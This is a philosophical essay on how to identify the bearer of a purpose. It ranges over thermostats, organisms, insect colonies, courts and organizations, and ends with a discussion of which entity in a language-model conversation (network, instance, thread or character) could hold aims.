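Biehl and Virgo say that to find the agents in a physical universe, we might first need a way to separate candidate systems from everything else, perhaps by defining what an individual or a boundary is. They set that problem aside and assume we already have a candidate with inputs and outputs. This assumption causes few problems for a mouse but is less straightforward for a thermostat.

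### Where does the thermostat end?

We could draw a line around the switch alone, around the switch and the heater, or around the whole house.

| What is inside the line | Inputs | Outputs | Where the room is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The switch | The warmth of the air, pushes on the lever | A closed or open circuit | Outside |
| The switch and an oil heater with its tank | The same, and deliveries of oil | Heat | Outside |
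| The whole house | The weather, deliveries of oil, pushes on the lever | Heat lost through the walls | Inside |

Where we draw the system's boundary affects whether there is a goal at all. Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it. A thermostat's switch only controls energy that stays outside it, so its behaviour is passive and can't be purposeful. If we include the heater and its tank of oil, the behaviour becomes active. If the heater is electric, its energy comes from the mains, so the behaviour is passive unless we also include the power station. Few people would say that a thermostat's purpose depends on whether the heater uses oil or electricity.

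Where we draw the system's boundary also affects what its goal is. The switch and heater together act on something outside them, the room, while the house keeps part of itself warm, much as a mammal regulates its own blood. If we include the householder, who turns the lever down whenever she goes on holiday, 68 degrees is no longer the goal, because this larger system regularly lets the room go cold. Its goal is more like keeping her comfortable without wasting fuel.

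The physical events are the same wherever we draw the line. The strip bends, the oil burns and the room warms up.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that an observer has to make first. They begin with four conditions for being an agent, based largely on work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each one depends on a choice:

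- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, and a wall falling to a wrecking ball doesn't. But one formal method for finding agents in a causal model gives different answers depending on which variables the model includes.
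- An agent has a goal. We need some principle for setting aside meaningless ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- An agent adapts. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts. It doesn't if only a change in its rule counts, since it always responds to 66 degrees in the same way.

The choice of boundary seems different from the others, because moving the boundary changes which system we are describing. About 8,600 people live in the City of London and nearly nine million in Greater London, but that doesn't make population a matter of perspective, since we only have to say which London we mean. Abel and colleagues accept that a different boundary may simply give us a different agent, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on the choice of boundary alone.

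The other choices seem to be more about what "agent" means. Two people can agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it adapts, but they could end the dispute by saying what they mean by "adapts".

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Following Dennett, they suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us predict and explain. If some frames do this much better than others, the choice is relative to our interests but hardly arbitrary. They leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim for later work. They give a good reason to specify the system before asking whether it has a goal, but they haven't shown that every choice of system is equally good.

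### The pilot and the ship

Some philosophers think living things have boundaries that no observer has to choose. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces this idea through several European critics of cybernetics, including Hans Jonas. These critics complained that cybernetics had described how a thing must behave to have a goal without explaining what makes something a single agent that could have one.

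Jonas gave the example of a pilot who steers a ship using instruments and motors. We readily say that the purpose belongs to the pilot, but a cyberneticist apparently has to say that it belongs to the pilot and the ship together, because signals and corrections pass through the whole arrangement. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the cyberneticist can say only that the purpose lies in the sensor, the motor, the connection between them and the organization of the whole.

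A cyberneticist could answer that the purpose lies in whatever does the steering, be it a pilot or a device. Jonas replied that a pilot holds his course for the sake of something else. If he is only following orders, we can describe him fairly well in terms of feedback, but then we have to explain the commander's purpose. The commander may be following orders too, but the chain has to stop at someone who has purposes of their own.

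Jonas traced purpose back to metabolism. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in material and rebuilding itself, and it dies if it stops. So it has one goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing. Metabolism also separates the organism from its surroundings.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made a similar idea more exact in 1972. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating that network and make it a distinct unit in space. The standard example is a cell, whose enzymes help make the membrane that keeps them together. A thermostat is not autopoietic, because it helps keep a room warm but does not produce itself.

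This explains why the thermostat's boundary was so easy to move. Nothing a thermostat does makes it a single thing, whereas the contents of a cell would soon fall apart without the membrane. But having a boundary isn't the same as having a purpose. Maturana and Varela at first thought biologists could describe living things without mentioning purposes, and Varela took a more favourable view of purposes only near the end of his life.

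Self-maintenance isn't enough to show that something has a goal. A candle flame's heat melts the wax and draws it up the wick, which keeps the flame burning, but the flame doesn't want to burn. The philosopher Mark Bickhard answers that organisms also maintain their ability to maintain themselves. A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it is increasing and changes direction when it decreases, whereas a flame can't switch to doing something else when the wax runs low. This difference is real, but it is largely the old idea of plasticity. Self-maintenance helps us identify which system has the goal, but we still need something like plasticity to explain why it counts as a goal.

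Staying alive is also too narrow to be the source of every purpose. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to breed and then dies. Nahas's own proposal accounts for this better, because it treats agents as pursuing a way of life, made up of activities that fit together over a whole life cycle.

Self-production also doesn't always determine where one organism ends. Aphids feed on sap that lacks some of the amino acids they need, and bacteria inside their cells make the missing ones. Neither can live for long without the other, so we could call them one self-maintaining system or two.

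### Parts with different aims

Even when we know an organism's boundaries, it may have no single goal. Okasha argues that we can sensibly attribute goals to a whole organism only if it has "unity of purpose". A person has this unity if her goals mostly fit together and her actions tend to further them. If she falls too far short of this, we can't say what she is trying to do. An evolved organism has it if its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, surviving and reproducing. Functions don't require this unity, because we attribute them to individual traits.

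In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome whose genes disrupt the development of sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, but all of them carry the X, instead of about half. So the male's courtship promotes his own reproduction, while his sperm production promotes the spread of a chromosome at his expense. The ant infected with a liver fluke is similarly divided, since its foraging benefits the ant and its evening climb benefits the fluke. Okasha says a biologist who treats either animal as fully unified will not understand what she sees.

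He also imagines a gene that causes a mother mouse to kill any pups that lack it. The gene could spread, so we could explain the killing by natural selection, but not by what the mouse is trying to achieve, because killing pups reduces the number of her surviving young.

Such conflicts are usually mild because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. In most animals, for example, each of a pair of chromosomes has the same chance of getting into an egg or sperm, so its genes can gain only by helping the whole animal to breed. If Okasha is right, it makes sense to talk about an animal's goals only if this suppression works fairly well.

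### Whose goal is a beehive's?

Okasha applies his test to organisms, but it also helps with insect colonies. When a swarm of honeybees needs a home, scouts inspect holes in trees and return to advertise them by dancing. Scouts dance longer for better holes, so more bees go to see those. Once enough scouts have gathered at one hole, the swarm gets ready to fly there. The biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues found that swarms usually choose the best site available, even though most scouts have seen only one. No bee compares the sites, so if anything chooses between them, it is the swarm.

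Reproduction divides the colony more. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Suppose the queen has mated with $k$ males, who have fathered equal numbers of workers. If we pick one of a worker's genes at random, the chance that another worker's son has inherited the same gene is, on average,

$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4k}.$$

| Male | Chance if the queen mated once | Chance if she mated with ten males |
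| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son | 0.375 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. A worker's genes would then spread best if her own eggs survived and the other workers' eggs didn't. Workers do eat one another's eggs, so nearly all the males that grow up are the queen's sons. The colony behaves as if it wanted to raise her sons, partly because the workers stop one another from raising their own.

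The queen of the buff-tailed bumblebee usually mates only once, so her workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to hers. Early in the summer they help her raise her young. Later many of them lay their own eggs and destroy hers, and sometimes they kill her. The nest and the bees are much the same as before, so the colony still has a boundary, but its members no longer act as a unit, and it is hard to say what the colony is trying to do.

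### Three judges

It can also be unclear what a group thinks even when its members cooperate perfectly. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. They agree that he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
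| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the court believes whatever most of its judges believe, it believes that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that he isn't liable. The court can avoid this by voting on the two premises and drawing the conclusion from them, in which case he is liable, or by voting only on the conclusion, in which case he isn't.

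The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No voting procedure can treat all members equally, treat all propositions alike, and still turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent set of group views. In *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that to stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. We therefore can't always work out a group's view on a question by counting its members' views on it, which is one reason List and Pettit treat some groups as agents in their own right.

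In another of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a firm are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do it only if three conditions hold: the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Suppose there are three workers, and each doubts a different condition. If they vote on each condition separately, each gets two votes out of three, so the firm buys the device to protect its workers, although all three of them think it shouldn't.

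The result depends on the voting procedure, which somebody chose. The same judges would find the defendant liable under one procedure and not under another, so "the court's view" may be only a name for whatever the procedure produces. This seems right for three strangers who vote once, but less convincing for a court that follows its own past rulings, including some that most of its present judges think are mistaken. A lawyer would predict that court's next decision better from its record than from the judges' opinions. The judges still do all the thinking, but the court has a view of its own to the extent that they think about how to keep its rulings consistent.

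### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British cyberneticist and management consultant Stafford Beer offered a way to attribute purposes to organizations without asking what anyone in them thinks. "The purpose of a system is what it does", he used to say, because he saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

In a 2025 blog post, "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does", the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander gave counterexamples to the saying that the purpose of a system is what it does. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients does not have the purpose of curing only two-thirds. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but that is not their purpose. He also complained that people use the saying to suggest that somebody wants an organization's bad results.

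Beer's defenders replied that the saying is a rule of thumb. It reminds people to judge an organization by its results instead of its mission statement, especially if those in charge know about the results and change nothing.

That is good advice, but the saying expresses it poorly. Every organization does thousands of things, and the saying doesn't help us choose between them. The word "constantly" doesn't help either, since the hospital constantly fails to cure a third of its patients. It would be better to ask which changes in its results an organization tries to correct. If the hospital's cure rate falls, somebody investigates, but if it rises, nobody tries to bring it back down to two-thirds.

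Suppose a job centre's managers have a target for the number of appointments. They hire more staff when appointments fall but do nothing when fewer clients find work. The job centre is then goal-directed towards appointments, whatever its stated mission. But perhaps nobody wanted appointments in place of jobs. A minister may have wanted a result that was easy to measure, while the managers want to meet their target and the staff want to keep their posts. We would need separate evidence about a person before accusing them of preferring appointments to jobs.

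What a system is directed at also depends on where we draw its boundary. If the minister looks at the employment figures every year and changes the target when they are bad, then the centre and the ministry together are directed at finding people work, even though the centre alone isn't.

### The candidates in a language model

Large language models are a hard case because a purpose behind their behaviour could belong to any of several things. When someone asks a chatbot for a poem, the user and the company that runs it both have purposes. If the choice of words reflects a further purpose, it might belong to the trained network, to the network as it runs in one conversation, or to the character the network presents.

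Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix means that we can interpret their behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not these are real. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the more obvious candidates for what we talk to. The trained network is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one set of desires. The hardware is no better a candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on many conversations at once.

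That leaves the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares it to an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world. But a company can switch models halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

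Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, is more doubtful that our ordinary ideas of a self apply. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and its computation could stop for a year between two tokens without affecting the result. A cook can't stop like that, because the pan keeps boiling. Each of the model's computations still takes account of the conversation so far, so Shanahan doesn't conclude that only the present moment could exist for such a system. In earlier work, he and his colleagues described models as playing roles. On one reading, this involves a simulator that is quite unlike an agent, and characters that come and go.

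The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner in a conversation with a language model is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked the lists of numbers that the model saves as it processes each token and uses in later steps. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the line began. The stored numbers carried this representation forward, and the line ended with "rabbit".

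Suppose the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model receives the text but not the stored numbers, so it has to process the text again and form its own plan. That plan might lead to a line ending in "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains successive minds instead of one thread.

They also think characters deserve more attention. A long conversation can push a model out of its usual role as a helpful assistant until it claims to be conscious. In a small experiment on one model, they took such a conversation and shifted the stored numbers from the model's own earlier replies towards the assistant's role. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that an earlier state helps to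 maintain the character.

They therefore add two candidates: the stretch of a conversation in which one character is active, and the machinery in a model that produces that character wherever it appears. The first is problematic because a new character would inherit the plans made while the old one was active. People usually say that Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848, was the same man afterwards, partly because he kept his memories.

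Chalmers concentrates on machinery, which is the right focus for a question about purposes, because the machinery determines whether an aim formed early in a conversation affects what follows. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects to this focus and complains that Chalmers neglects experience.

### How definite does a bearer have to be?

Jonas would say that every purpose needs a definite bearer. This gives the right answer about the pilot and the ship, but "definite" can mean either having an exact boundary or being one distinct thing. Mount Everest is one mountain even though it has no exact boundary. A swarm of bees has no exact boundary either, since some of its scouts are always away, but it can choose a home. Requiring an exact boundary is therefore too strict, and might exclude even an aphid.

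Abel and colleagues would say that a purpose is relative to the boundary we choose. That works well for the thermostat and the job centre, where different boundaries enclose different goals. But we can't create a purpose by drawing a boundary. A boundary around one judge and the courtroom clock encloses nothing that has a view about contracts. And the householder pushed the lever because she wanted a warm room, whether or not we count her as part of the system.

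On the most permissive view, a purpose is a pattern and doesn't need to belong to a single system. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a view like this about the characters in chatbots. Attributing beliefs and desires to a character is a more efficient way to predict the conversation than using a lower-level description. On Dennett's view, that is enough for the character to exist and have a mind, even if several models produce it in turn.

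A purposeful-seeming pattern can appear even when its supposed owner doesn't exist. When people rest their fingers on the pointer of a Ouija board, it may spell out messages that seem to come from a named, bad-tempered spirit, although nobody feels that they are pushing. The sitters may be able to predict the next word by asking what the spirit wants. The anger is a real pattern in the messages, but the sitters make the small pushes that move the pointer, and their memories keep the spirit's character consistent. We can describe the messages as having a goal, but if we call that goal somebody's purpose, we need something that had the purpose. The only candidate we can rule out is the spirit.

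So a purpose does need a bearer, meaning something whose earlier state was about the outcome and helped bring it about. The bearer can have vague edges or many parts, and different purposes in one piece of behaviour can have different bearers. If the company switches models and the line ends in "habit", the poem still rhymes. The request for a rhyme is in the transcript, so the new model can take up that aim, but the plan to end with "rabbit" belonged only to the instance that formed it.
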